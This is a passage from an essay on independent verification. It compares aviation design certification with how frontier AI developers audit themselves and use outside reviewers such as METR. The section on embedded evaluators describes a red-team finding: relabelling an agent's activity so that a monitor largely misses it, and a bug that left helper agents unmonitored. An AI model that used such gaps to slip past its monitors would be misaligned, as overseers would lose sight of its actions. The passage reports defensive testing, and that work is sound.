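The main reply to the self-review objection is to have one group set requirements and another verify that a design meets them. The Columbia board wanted to take responsibility for requirements away from the shuttle programme for a similar reason. *21.A.231 Scope*, which contains the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules and guidance for aircraft designers, goes into more detail about each check. It requires a company to have an "independent verification function", meaning that someone who did not create the evidence of a design's compliance must check that evidence and sign the documents.

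European rules require that no single failure have a catastrophic effect. Suppose a manufacturer is designing an airliner with software that pushes the nose down when a sensor reading indicates that it is too high.

| Step | Who does it | What happens to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The company's airworthiness office | Interprets the rule, asks EASA if in doubt, and adds it to the certification programme |
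| Demonstrate | Design engineers | Analyse what happens if the sensor fails, run simulator tests and write up the evidence |
| Verify | A compliance verification engineer | Checks the test programme and the evidence, then signs or sends them back |
| Assemble | The airworthiness office | Checks that every document is complete and signs the set for release |
| Declare | The head of the design organisation | Signs a declaration that the aircraft complies |
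| Certify | EASA | Decides whether to issue the certificate |

Another group inside the company monitors whether everyone follows the procedure. British rules put the central steps in the same order. The UK CAA's *AMC-ELA No 2 to 21.A.239(a) Design assurance system* starts with suitable analyses and tests, followed by the formal demonstration of compliance and then verification by a nominated independent engineer.

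Suppose the design engineers assume, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX, that a pilot will respond to a false activation in about four seconds. The verification engineer has no stake in that assumption and can ask for the simulator records. If one pilot took more than ten seconds, the verification engineer can refuse to sign off until the designers add a second sensor or find better evidence.

This independence is narrow. The verification engineer works for the manufacturer, and EASA's guidance allows the engineer to work alongside the people who prepare the evidence. Each subject normally has only one such engineer, so the same person may check the same colleagues for years. The arrangement guards well against people's leniency towards their own work, but much less well against loyalty to the company. The engineer also checks whether a design meets a requirement, not whether the requirement is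 good enough. In aviation, a public regulator judges the requirements. An AI developer mostly writes its own, so somebody has to check those as well.

### Separating the roles at an AI developer

Schuett's 2022 paper was the first detailed proposal for applying the three lines to AI developers. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, risk managers and lawyers the second, and internal audit the third. Schuett advised companies against giving second-line duties to their technical safety teams, since these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. The advice also makes sense because somebody who trains a model to be honest is building part of the product and should not be the only judge of whether the training worked. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company denies disbanding, combined the two roles.

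In the 2023 paper, Schuett argued that the people who develop a model often also test it, and might play down a worrying result, "consciously or not", because they want to release the model. An internal auditor could sit in when staff discuss the results and check whether the company had followed its safety framework. The auditor would report to the board, whose part-time members otherwise depend on what executives tell them. Schuett had no data on how often developers misread their own tests. He also warned that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it.

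A follow-up, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), considers whether to use employees, who are a smaller threat to trade secrets, or outsiders, who are more independent. It also considers how often to audit, since findings go out of date quickly but constant audits would disrupt everyone's work.

Anthropic tried separating roles in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models would act against its interests in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Two other employees reviewed the report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also reviewed it and had access to unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

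The next year's reviews provide some evidence on how developers judge themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. It relied partly on a staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had seen only the report's evidence, but they accepted it because of their own tests and other information. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk. The miscounted answer may just have been a slip, but it favoured the company, and the company's own checks had not caught it.

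METR disagreed with Anthropic again over the models covered by the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews part of the assessment. This takes almost no expert time, but it is a very direct form of self-review.

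### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

A reviewer who receives only a report has to judge a system from its owner's description. "Embedded" evaluators work inside the developer, with access much like an employee's, but are employed by an outside organisation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trials and proposes terms for later ones.

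In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The evaluator could change one setting to relabel an agent's activity so that it was much less likely to be monitored. A separate bug left some helper agents unmonitored. METR thought the labelling flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The evaluator needed an outsider's suspicion as well as inside access to find it, which supports the case for embedding. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

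An investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was harder. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR did not charge for its September 2026 evaluation of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. It still depended on Anthropic for access, which for that evaluation included ten business days with the model. Anthropic could also edit METR's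 summary before METR approved the final text.

Deeper access has also come with less freedom to publish. For one review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but had removed nothing, and that their conclusions had not changed. METR then used its wider access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

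METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them, which is much better than silence. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement much as they once had to trust Anthropic's, though METR has less reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that outside evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies and that disputes over publishing already threaten its independence. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request an outside review when the August report came out, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

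Evaluators can also become designers. METR recommended improvements to the staff survey in Anthropic's February report and then reviewed a planned revision of the report. A reviewer may go easier on a document that includes their suggestions. To address this, METR published both reviews and advised readers to rely on the one it wrote before the changes. An evaluator who works at a company all year, recommends fixes and tests them will face the problem much more often.

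Charnock and colleagues think permanent evaluators are worth that risk because AI systems change so quickly. They suggest that the embedded team's colleagues elsewhere periodically review its findings. They also cite rules in other industries, such as the one-year wait before certain senior American bank examiners may work for a bank they supervised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes waiting periods for moves in both directions, and standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

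### What separation costs

| Arrangement | Speed | Access | Scarce expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety group checks its own requirements | Fastest | Complete | One team does both jobs |
| A second engineer verifies each design | Documents wait for a signature | Nearly complete, since the engineer is an employee | At least two qualified people for each subject |
| Internal audit | Interviews and document reviews take staff time | Broad, if managers cooperate | Auditors who also understand AI |
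| Outsiders review a written report | Little work for the developer, but slow results | Limited to what the developer shares | Specialists for a short period |
| Outsiders work inside the company | Staff have to vet, equip and supervise them, but they can investigate quickly | Deepest, with limits on what they may publish | Specialists at each developer, all year |

The delay can matter as much as the staff time. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its two reviews on 20 October and 5 November. A review that arrives more than three months later can improve the next report but cannot affect an earlier decision to use or release a model. Embedded evaluators could raise a problem during training, although the current arrangements give them no right to stop the work.

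The hardest problem to avoid is a shortage of experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the battery company's safety group writes 100 requirements and ten contain a serious mistake. If the writers check their own work, they find two of the mistakes, leaving eight. An engineer who did not write the requirements finds six, leaving four. But the company has only a few people who understand burning cells, and the new checker used to be one of its best requirement writers. If the remaining writers now make 20 mistakes instead of ten, the checker finds 12 and eight remain, so the separate check has made the batteries no safer.
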